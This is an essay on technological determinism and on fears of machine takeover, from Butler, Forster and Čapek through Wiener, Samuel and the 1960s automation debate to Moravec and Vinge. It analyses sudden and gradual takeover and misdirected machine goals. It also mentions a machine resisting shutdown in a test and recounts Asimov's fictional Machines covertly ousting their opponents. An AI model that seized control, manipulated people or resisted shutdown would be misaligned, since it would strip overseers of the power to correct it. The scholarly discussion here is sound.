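# Technological determinism and the fear that machines will take over

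## What technological determinism claims, and two ways machines can be out of control

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society must adapt to it. Weaker versions claim only that there is a strong tendency for this to happen. Scholars often trace the idea to the early twentieth-century American economist Thorstein Veblen and, before him, to Karl Marx. Marx claimed in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists, but scholars still disagree about whether he was a determinist.

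People have voiced the fear that machines will take over since the 1860s, and it now comes up in parliaments and share prospectuses. Some hold that the fear is rational, others that it rests on confusion about what machines are, and others that companies promote it because it is profitable. Determinism matters to this dispute because anyone who believes that technology follows its own course has a reason to doubt that people could stop a dangerous machine from being built. It is harder to say whether the fear depends on that belief, and the answer varies with which kind of determinism is meant.

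### How technology develops, and what it does to society

Technological determinism combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about how it affects society. Either could be true without the other. The economist Robert Heilbroner considered them separately in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967).

Heilbroner believed that technology develops in one main sequence, so the steam-mill follows the hand-mill, and no society reaches hydroelectric power before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before it has used electricity. As evidence, he pointed out that several inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time, that most advances are small steps from what exists, and that scientists can say roughly what will be possible in twenty-five or even fifty years. He explained the sequence by arguing that a society can apply only what it knows, and that it needs the materials,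 skills and supporting industries to build what it has imagined. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained an expensive toy. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder, and no one could have built a steam industry before metalworkers could cast large cylinders accurately. Heilbroner granted that none of this is proof, since one machine coming after another does not show that it had to.

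In the hard version of the claim about development, technologies appear in a fixed order that nothing people want can change. In the soft version, knowledge and skill limit what can come next, but people choose which possibilities to pursue and how fast. Heilbroner's final position was close to the soft version. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then in England, where the system did not become established for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support for it, high wages and no guild traditions.

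The claim about society also comes in two strengths. A hard determinist holds that a given technology brings a given social order. Heilbroner's best evidence for this was the workplace. Hand-mill technology needed craftsmen, who could work varying hours at home or in a small shop. Steam power needed less-skilled workers in one building, supervised by managers and working to the machinery's schedule. But the Soviet Union ran on much the same machines as capitalist countries, under a different political order, and Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have come closer to the truth by writing "industrial manager" in place of "industrial capitalist". He settled for what the philosopher William James had called soft determinism. He thought nobody could tell in 1967 whether the computer would bring capitalists or commissars, but that it would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats.

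Few people defend the hard versions of both claims together. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner called that combination "naive technological determinism", the idea that technology develops from an internal dynamic alone and then moulds society to fit.

### Bimber's three readings

The terms "hard" and "soft" describe how strong a determinist claim is, but not why technology would be so difficult to steer. Determinists differ on that question more than their shared label suggests. In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted their writings into three readings, which the philosopher Marco Buzzoni takes as his starting point in *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?* (2020).

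On the nomological reading (from the Greek for "law"), technology develops much as nature does, and people cannot significantly guide it. Heilbroner's sequence of mills is an example if read strictly, to mean that every society that industrialises must pass from hand to steam to electricity whatever its members prefer. Buzzoni finds it hard to name anyone who held this view in its pure form. His best candidate is Theodore Kaczynski, the American who sent letter bombs in a campaign against modern technology, but even Kaczynski allowed for one free act, revolution.

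On the normative reading, technology becomes autonomous through human conduct, when people stop arguing about ends and base their decisions on efficiency or productivity instead. Taylor Dotson's *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (2015) gives an example from the historian Shane Hamilton. In the mid-twentieth-century United States, powerful people used the new word "agribusiness" to present large, centralised, industrial farming as the next stage of agriculture. The government then pushed farming in that direction, though no law of nature required it, and the public hardly considered the drawbacks.

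Bimber's remaining reading is that technologies people make deliberately go on to have effects that nobody planned. For example, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, hoped in 1999 that it would bring more understanding and harmony among the people it connected. The historian G. Pascal Zachary contrasts that hope with the scams, fabrications and surveillance that came with the Web, in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Bimber thought this reading was neither technological nor deterministic, and Buzzoni drops it for that reason. That seems right, because wars and tax laws have unplanned effects too, and an effect that surprises people is nearly the opposite of one that follows from a fixed law.

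Which reading is correct matters to anyone afraid of machines, because under the nomological reading nothing can be done, while under the normative one people could take back the decisions they have stopped making. Scholars disagree about which reading fits the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the writer most often called a determinist. Buzzoni finds passages in Ellul that come close to the nomological view, whereas Dotson argues that Ellul blamed society for excluding every value except efficiency from its decisions. These interpretations are compatible up to a point, since a writer can describe an outcome as relentless and still think that human neglect produced it.

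### Social construction, momentum and the question of scale

The main rival to determinism is the social construction of technology, the view that social groups, interests and choices decide which technologies are built and what form they take. Its standard example is the bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker analysed in 1984. They showed that people saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s in different ways. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while women and older riders saw a machine that would throw them on their heads. When the air-filled tyre appeared, its makers offered it as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not much mind vibration, made fun of it until riders who used it began to win. The low-wheeled design came to look like the obvious one only after these groups had agreed on what a bicycle was for.

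Most historians have sided with this approach. According to MIT's (1994) summary of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, those who look closely at where technologies come from generally find that they are social products, open to democratic control. But social construction has a weakness, which Winner complained about in his essay on artifacts. Taken literally, it suggests that "technical things do not matter at all", so a historian who has found the powerful people behind a machine has nothing left to explain.

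Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, tried to reconcile the two views. His idea of technological momentum is that large technical systems are open to choice when new and hard to redirect once established. An electricity network begins as a handful of generators and wires, which a city can accept, alter or refuse. Later it includes manufacturers, utility companies, banks that have lent against future revenue, and engineers trained to run it, all of whom have reasons to keep it as it is. Laws have also been written to suit it. Hughes therefore thought social construction describes the early years of a system better and determinism the later ones.

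Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that scale matters as well. He complained that "technological determinism" had become a term used mainly by critics to dismiss people. He preferred to treat it as a family of claims that put more weight on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. On this view, determinist and constructivist accounts can each be valid within limits, and the most important limit is the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one workshop over ten years will find many arguments, accidents and choices, while someone who compares many countries over two centuries will find them adopting much the same machines, which Dafoe attributes to military and economic competition.

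Dafoe's point helps with a common argument against determinism. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) cites the ancient water mill and the Betamax video cassette as technologies that never fully developed. Betamax is a fair counterexample to the claim that every invention must succeed. But it lost to another video cassette, and households got their recorders anyway, so the choice of format, though real, made little difference at the scale of home video. The water mill is a poor example because archaeologists have found since the 1980s that water mills were widespread in the Roman Empire. Hero's steam engine, which stayed a toy, would be a better example, though Heilbroner could answer that his sequence applied only to societies interested in developing a technology of production.

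### Winner on autonomous technology

Before his essay on artifacts, Winner wrote a long book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), about why so many thoughtful people believe that technology is out of control. He uses the title as a general label for all such beliefs. He cites the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who compared the spread of technical civilisation to a biological process beyond human control, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who feared that people were becoming servants of the machine they had made to serve them. Winner thought the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and so wanted to explain its popularity among sober writers.

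His explanation starts from the word "autonomy". For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws that it gives itself, rather than being ruled from outside. People expect human will to rule technology from outside, so to call technology autonomous is to admit that human will has failed to govern it. Ellul went further and said that human autonomy cannot survive alongside technical autonomy. Winner found several different complaints under this heading, none of which requires machines to have desires. In some, an expanding technology gradually remakes the human world. In others, large systems seem to grow by themselves, or individuals feel dwarfed by equipment that they cannot live without.

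Winner acknowledged the dangers of talking this way. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi state, and Winner was struck by how willingly audiences accepted this explanation. He also quoted Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, who responded to talk of people in the grip of their weapons by saying, "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner conceded that such criticisms make a great deal of sense, but he kept to his subject because he thought ordinary political talk left important questions about technology unasked.

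By 2001 Winner's target had changed. In his essay "Where Technological Determinism Went", he observed that scholars had worked hard to discredit determinism and that talk of inevitability was out of academic fashion (Shaw Garlock, *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*). Nearly everyone else still believed that people must scramble to keep up with changes that no one can debate or judge. Winner allowed that the new theories were useful for reconstructing past choices, but found them "distinctly impotent" on matters still undecided. He returned to the theme in a 2020 prize speech. Winner (2021) writes in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* that scholars tend to warn the public about a danger only once it is too entrenched to fix.

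Zachary thinks that nothing fundamental has changed since 2001. His main example is an October 2025 video lecture by the US senator Bernie Sanders, who said that everybody agrees artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world and that the disagreement is over who will benefit. Zachary overstates the case when he calls this wholly deterministic, because Sanders treated the technology's arrival as settled but its effects as open, and proposed a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich. Sanders came close to combining the hard claim about development with a very soft claim about society, as a good deal of political talk about AI probably does.

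Winner's complaint shows that refuting determinism among historians has done little to change what other people believe, though it does not show that determinism is true. Believing in determinism still has effects, because citizens who think they can only adapt to technology will leave decisions about it to someone else.

### Technology out of control and a machine out of control

George Kateb, one of the critics Winner discusses, scoffed at the idea that machines might develop "a volition of their own" and make servants of their makers. That worry differs from the ones in Winner's book, and many arguments about AI go wrong by confusing them.

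Autonomous technology means technology as a whole developing beyond anyone's deliberate control, whether or not any single machine acts by itself. Machine autonomy is a particular machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions without human direction. Either can occur without the other. An arms race could escape the control of every government in it even if every missile launch required a human order, and a program could act against its operators' wishes in a country that governed technology carefully. A machine can also be autonomous and still under control, as when an autopilot flies for hours without direction and does what the airline wants. People lose control when the machine acts against their wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio blame confusion about autonomy for much of the fear of AI.

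Both problems can occur together in AI. Mihály Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, points out that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a few actors can force later generations onto the path they have chosen, an effect known as lock-in. He adds that AI can be both software and an autonomous agent. A society might then be unable to abandon a system that, unlike a railway gauge or a keyboard layout, makes decisions.

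Takeover means that machines hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. In a sudden takeover, machines acting against human wishes seize that power faster than people can respond. In a gradual one, people in firms, armies and government offices hand over decisions bit by bit until they can no longer reverse the process. Each step may be voluntary and even sensible, and no machine has to disobey. The sudden kind depends mostly on machine autonomy, and the gradual kind mostly on technology as a whole escaping control, so evidence for one may be poor evidence for the other. For example, a machine resisting being switched off in a test is weak evidence that governments are losing the ability to do without machines.

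Both parts of the definition matter. Damage that people can undo, however bad, is an accident. Dependence alone does not meet the definition either. Modern cities could not give up electricity, but the power grid makes no decisions.

### Where a fear comes from and whether it is justified

The fear of takeover can be promoted for gain and still be either rational or irrational, although people often treat these as three rival verdicts. People who call the fear rational or irrational are judging how well it fits the frightened person's evidence, including evidence about how bad the outcome would be. If they say that someone promotes it for gain, they are describing how it began or spread. Philosophers of science draw a similar line between the context of discovery (how someone came to an idea) and the context of justification (the reasons for accepting it).

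Whether someone profits from promoting a fear therefore does not show whether the fear is justified. The same fear can also be rational for an engineer who has studied the systems but not for someone who has only seen a film about them. Even if everything AI companies said about AI risk were advertising, the risk could still be large or small.

Zachary regards the letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt in August 1939 as the model for later warnings about new technology. Written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, it warned that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and it drew attention to German interest in uranium. It also urged the government to support faster experimental work by physicists, so the people giving the warning belonged to the profession that stood to benefit. They were right about the bomb, but the German threat was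 much weaker than they feared, since Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one. Roosevelt could not have worked out which part of the warning was right from the fact that physicists stood to gain.

Who makes a claim does matter when listeners have little other evidence. Most people cannot inspect an AI system and have to rely on what others tell them, and they have less reason to trust a seller who gains from being believed. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, an essay on how people talk about new technology, notes that venture capitalists want to hear deterministic claims in sales pitches, and that such claims can be hopeful or fearful. An investor who hears one has good reason to trust it less and look for evidence that does not depend on the person making the pitch. The seller's motive weakens the support for the claim but gives no reason to believe the opposite.

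## Stories of machine takeover from Samuel Butler to the 1960s

Novelists and playwrights wrote about machines taking over before any scientist did. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of AI's risks to whole societies, credits Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920 with recognising the danger before the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Čapek imagined machines that turn on their makers, but in most of the other stories people cause the takeover themselves, and the writers disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented it.

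### Butler's evolving machines

Butler was an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand when a Christchurch newspaper, the *Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its argument to machinery. He treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life, from which later machines descended. Since machines were improving far faster than human bodies, he expected the machines people built to succeed them as the superior race.

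In the letter, people drive the process by building, feeding and repairing the machines, which have no desires of their own, and more people take up this work every day. Butler thought humans would end up in roughly the same position as horses and dogs, well looked after and possibly better off than before, because the machines would still need their labour. He nevertheless called on people to destroy every machine immediately. He said any objection that this was impossible would only prove that "the mischief is already done" and that human servitude had begun.

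The reply is clever, but it shows only that Victorians depended on steam engines, not that steam engines ruled them. Butler may not have been entirely serious either. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* presents him as a man who saw where machines were heading and feared it, yet two years later he took nearly the opposite view. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of early writing on evolving machines, notes that in "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865) Butler suggested that people and machines evolving together might increase human physical and mental powers.

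Butler gave the argument its fullest form in *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator reaches a country whose people keep broken machines in a museum, and he gets into trouble for carrying a watch. About four hundred years earlier, a professor had convinced the country that machines would supplant humanity, and the narrator translates his treatise, the "Book of the Machines". The professor argues that machines could become conscious even if they are not now, since molluscs have hardly any consciousness and higher animals still developed it. He compares machines, which need human help to breed, to red clover, which needs bumblebees but is still said to reproduce.

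His best argument is that competition forces people to keep advancing machinery, whether or not they like where it leads, because anyone who fails to use and improve the best available machines falls behind. This would happen even if no machine had a will of its own. Dafoe gives a very similar explanation of why countries end up adopting much the same technology. The professor also worried, as *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* notes, that people would grow weak once machines did everything for them and natural selection no longer tested them.

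The Erewhonians stopped the process by destroying every machine invented in the previous 271 years and outlawing new inventions. They settled on 271 years after a long argument over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen liked. Butler allowed that a society could refuse its machines, but in his story the struggle between machinists and anti-machinists killed half the population. He also set the story in a country with no neighbour that might keep its machines and use them to advantage.

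### Forster's dependence and Čapek's market

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a machine taking over without evolution or competition. People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation with distant friends. Most are content and find first-hand experience rather frightening. They have forgotten that humans built the Machine, and have begun to worship it. Each worker knows one small part of it well, but nobody understands the whole. When the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, begins to fail, people complain about the noises in their music and then get used to them. Eventually the Machine stops and they die, although exiles on the surface survive.

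In Forster's story, the Machine never plots against anyone. A young man named Kuno tells his mother that "we cannot make it do our will now", but by then nobody has the skill to act on his warning. Earlier generations could have kept that skill, or kept some way of living without the Machine. Hughes also thought that large technical systems become hard to redirect with age, but he had in mind engineers and bankers who actively defend a system, whereas Forster's people let their knowledge lapse. The story fits the idea of takeover awkwardly, because people have irrecoverably lost power to an apparatus that decides very little and is itself falling apart.

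Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* opened in Prague early in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its Robots are artificial people made of flesh, whom a company manufactures and sells as workers. Early in the play, the general manager, Domin, compares making them to making gasoline motors. He says a motor needs no ornaments and a worker does not need to feel happy or play the piano, so the company leaves such things out. Customers buy Robots by the million. When human workers rebel against losing their jobs, governments arm Robots to suppress the revolt, and then use Robots to fight wars. The Robots finally organise and kill everyone except one builder, Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

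While the Robots surround the factory, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Dr Gall, who runs the company's physiological research, confesses that he made some Robots more like people. He did it for Helena, Domin's wife, who hoped that Robots with souls would understand humans and hate them less. Busman, the business manager, replies that the altered Robots were far too few to matter. He blames the sheer number of Robots, which he says the managers never controlled because the whole world was ordering them. Alquist blames the shareholders and their dividends.

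In Čapek's play, the company could have closed the factory, as Helena begged it to, and governments could have refused to arm the Robots they bought, but all of them had something to gain by carrying on. Even after the revolt begins, Domin plans new factories in every country, each making Robots of its own nationality, so that they will hate one another and never unite again. By the end the Robots have wills of their own, and their leader, Radius, says he wants to be master over people, so machine autonomy plays a part here that it does not in Butler or Forster. But Čapek thought audiences gave the Robots too much attention. Responding to a London discussion of the play that included George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

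### Asimov's complaint

By the time Isaac Asimov began writing about robots, around 1940, he was tired of stories in which a robot destroys its maker. He called the belief that this must happen the "Frankenstein complex", a phrase he used in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". He argued that people put handles on knives and insulation on wires, so engineers would presumably build safeguards into robots too. His own robots obey three laws, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either.

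Asimov's complaint is fair for the cruder robot stories of the 1920s and 1930s, but it hardly applies to Butler or Forster, whose machines never turn on anyone. Asimov also wrote one of the more interesting takeover stories, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four great Machines run the world economy. They reason that the law against harming a human being must apply above all to humanity as a whole, and that humanity would suffer if it lost them. So they arrange small economic failures that push their opponents out of influential jobs. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who works this out, is pleased, and says that wars and other conflicts can now be avoided and that only the Machines are inevitable. The law meant to protect people has led the Machines to take control, and nobody in the story can reverse it.

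### Turing's remarks of 1951

Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computer science, raised the subject twice in 1951. In a BBC talk that May, he said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled. He said that pigs or rats might also overtake humanity in principle, but the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

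In the other talk, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He reasoned that they would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, people should "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) records that he drew on Butler when picturing the place of machines in nature and society, and that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the "Book of the Machines" "disturbingly prophetic".

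Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this passage. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed it in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff", while others read it as satire of intellectuals who feared for their own jobs. Turing certainly enjoyed provoking people, but he could do so and still make a real argument. The argument is incomplete because he did not explain why machines cleverer than people would want control or how they would get it. His wartime colleague I. J. Good later described an intelligence explosion, in which machines might very quickly become far more intelligent than people, but that does not settle the question of control either.

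### Wiener against Samuel

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He explained how people might lose control of machines even if the machines had no ambitions. He had been working on the idea for years. In a draft article from 1949, he compared machines to the genies of fable, who grant exactly what people ask for. *The New York Times* had invited the article but declined to print it as it stood. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* reproduces the draft.

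Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, began by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put into it. People inferred from this that they could always interfere with a machine, and so they laughed at Butler. Wiener answered with a checkers program that IBM had developed. It adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position by going over the record of past games, and after ten to twenty hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener said that such machines had, to that extent, escaped their makers' effective control.

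Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does. But he warned that if it acts much faster than they can think, they may understand it only after the damage is done, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. An off switch does not solve this, because people also need to know when to use it. He compared them to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

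Wiener then considered what happens when a fast machine has the wrong instructions. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory, which an owner programs for maximum productivity. The factory can bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to fight nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

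Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This was his weakest argument, and it made him easier to answer. Human slaves resist partly because they have interests of their own, and Wiener doesn't explain anywhere else in the article why a machine would have any.

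Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives its best-known lines. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel accepted that programs might one day revise those rules, or even design better machines, but said they would have to be told how. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise believed either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

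Samuel's reply counters the slave comparison and the expectation that computers would come to resent people, but it is much weaker against the rest of Wiener's case. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do. The trouble would start with what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions," because a programmer who sets the main goal may never examine the steps that a machine works out for reaching it. Everything in the checkers program came from Samuel, yet he could not predict its moves well enough to beat it. Samuel treated control as a question of where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener was concerned with whether anyone could foresee and correct what the machine did.

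Commenting on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) made a good point about blame when he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. Nothing like the catastrophes Wiener feared had happened by 1981, but his main warning applied only if fast learning machines were put in charge of important matters, and very few were at the time.

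Samuel's employer, IBM, also had an interest in the argument, since it made its money selling computers and stood to gain from calming people's fears about them. A demonstration of the checkers program had raised the company's share price, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told readers that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". IBM's interest does not make him wrong, and he knew the program better than anyone, but a reader in 1960 had reason to check his argument as carefully as Wiener's.

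Both men assumed that people could decide what to do about computers. Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, was less sure. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, quotes him as saying that trying to stop the computer would be like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea. People could build dams to direct the water, but anyone who tried to stop it would be swamped.

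### The automation scare

Most Americans who worried about computers in the early 1960s were thinking about their jobs. Wiener shared that concern and wrote in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". Unemployment had averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961 and was still above 5 per cent in 1964, despite several years of growth. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), one camp, the structuralists, blamed automation, while the other, the expansionists, blamed weak demand, meaning people and businesses were not spending enough to keep everyone in work. The main trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay.

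In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It described revolutions in weapons, human rights and what it called cybernation, the combination of computers with automatic machinery. "The Triple Revolution" argued that cybernated industry could produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. Wages would then no longer be a sensible way to share out that output, it argued, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. Modern Age, a conservative quarterly, counted thirty-four signers, among them the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and reported that more than five hundred newspapers and magazines had discussed the document. Heilbroner also signed it, three years before his essay on whether machines make history.

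Another signer, Harrington (1965), set out some of the evidence in *Statues of Daedalus*. He reported that output per hour of work had grown by 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947, but by 3.1 per cent between 1958 and 1963 and by 3.6 per cent between 1960 and 1963. In 1964 ten men could make as many engine blocks as 400 had made ten years before. The engine-block comparison is striking but covers only one kind of factory. The faster growth since 1960 is weak evidence of a revolution, because productivity usually climbs quickly when an economy recovers from a recession, as the American economy was then doing.

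Sceptics answered with surveys of industry. The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of the thirty-six largest industries, which found that computers were unlikely to spread in sixteen of them over the following decade. Computers might control production in fourteen others, but eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. In the magazine's letters pages, the sociologist Daniel Bell accused Donald Michael, who had written a pamphlet called *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*, of an "apocalyptic vision". Bell objected to Michael's claim that computers would affect the economy in a radically different way from earlier machines.

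Congress had meanwhile set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. It reported in February 1966 that productivity growth had risen since the war, but not nearly enough to support talk of a revolution. It found that unemployment had stayed high because demand had grown too slowly. Technology determined which workers lost their jobs but had little to do with overall unemployment. In the commission's phrase, technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for families.

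Employment figures soon supported the commission's view. Unemployment fell to 3.8 per cent in 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969, and the number of employed Americans rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 78 million in 1969. A large tax cut in 1964 had increased demand, as the expansionists wanted. The Vietnam War makes the figures harder to interpret, because it added government spending and took hundreds of thousands of young men out of the job market. Still, if computers had been abolishing the need for labour, neither tax cuts nor a war should have restored full employment so easily. The fears of the 1950s "didn't pan out", as Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* puts it. The employment record is strong evidence against the memorandum's forecast, but it has little bearing on Wiener's warning, because a country with full employment can still put a fast machine in charge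 of its missiles.

### Evolution, revolt, dependence and misdirected purpose

Takeover stories of this period describe four processes, and some combine more than one. In stories of evolution, such as Butler's and Turing's, machines improve until they surpass people. Butler's version depends most on technological determinism, because people could stop improving machines if whoever stopped first did not lose out to competitors. Stories of revolt, such as Čapek's, need machines that act for themselves and against their owners, but do not depend on determinism. Čapek's managers and governments could have stopped at several points if they had been willing to give up the profits and the soldiers.

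In stories of dependence, people hand over their work to machines and then forget how to do it. Forster's story is the clearest example, and Butler's letter is partly one too. The remedy is to preserve the relevant skills, which is easy early on but impossible once everyone who has them has died. In stories of misdirected purpose, a machine pursues the goal its makers gave it rather than the one they intended. Wiener thought people could prevent this by choosing goals very carefully and making sure they could follow what a machine was doing in time to correct it. Samuel's refutation mostly missed this danger because a machine can pursue the wrong goal without having a will of its own.

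Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" is harder to classify. It looks like a case of misdirected purpose, because the Machines follow a rule their engineers gave them to a conclusion the engineers never intended. But Susan Calvin thinks the Machines understood what people wanted better than people did.

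## Late twentieth-century predictions that machines would succeed humans

Between 1988 and 2000, several engineers and writers revived Butler's idea that machines would evolve past people, and most predicted when it would happen. They generally believed nobody could prevent it, though some hedged. Several were delighted by the prospect, but Bill Joy, a software engineer who accepted much of the forecast, was horrified and asked scientists to stop.

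### Moravec's arithmetic

Hans Moravec, who helped set up the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, spent the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 he had one that succeeded three times out of four, but it needed five hours to travel 90 feet. He concluded that robots were clumsy mainly because their computers were too weak. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to equal humans within forty years. He thought this would lead to a "postbiological" world, with humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

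Moravec based his dates on a calculation that he explained for general readers in *Rise of the Robots* (1999). The image-processing layer of the human retina checks each of about a million small regions of the view for edges or movement about ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as that layer, which weighs about 0.02 grams. Multiplying by that ratio gives 75 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion.

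He thought a typical personal computer of 1999 was about a million times less powerful than a brain, and that the industry would close the gap in thirty or forty years. This forecast was more cautious than the trend of the 1990s implied. Computer power per dollar was then doubling every year, and a factor of a million is about twenty doublings, so at that rate the gap would have closed in twenty years.

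The weakest step is extrapolating from the retina to the rest of the brain, since nobody knew whether other brain tissue does a similar amount of computation per gram. Moravec's own estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold over the years, and his predicted date slipped by more than forty years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he had put the requirement at a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort like the Apollo programme could reach it in ten years. For *Mind Children* he counted neurons and got 10 trillion, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. For his next book he compared volumes instead and got 100 trillion, which he expected in a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

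Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, attributed AI's decades of disappointing results to a lack of computing power. He found that AI programs had run at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect, because research budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Once researchers had faster machines, in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country.

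In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 article for *Wired* based on an interview with Moravec, Charles Platt reported his argument for how better robots could come to replace people. Moravec expected robots to do every job better than people by around 2040. Robots would run companies, and governments would tax those companies to give everyone a pension from birth. Some companies would move work into space, where there were minerals and no regulations. If one of them went bankrupt, it might leave its research robots there with nobody in charge, and they would compete and evolve until they wanted the Earth as well. Moravec expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He regarded the robots as humanity's children and gave his projection at least a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

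When Platt asked about people who did not want any of this, Moravec said that "progress is inflicted on people", as evolution is, and that he and his colleagues were like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. But he also said he only wanted to give people a choice, since they could decline to buy a robot that cleaned the house. These answers are hard to reconcile, because even if households can refuse robots, companies whose rivals use them cannot do so for long, and people never decide together in Moravec's story whether to have robots at all. He was less fatalistic about the details. He agreed with Platt that an economy of robot companies would be unstable, and said that everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws controlling them.

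### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the case for inevitability more carefully. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human minds take over technological progress and people can no longer foresee what comes next. He thought this might happen through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Like Moravec, he based his argument mainly on the steady improvement of hardware.

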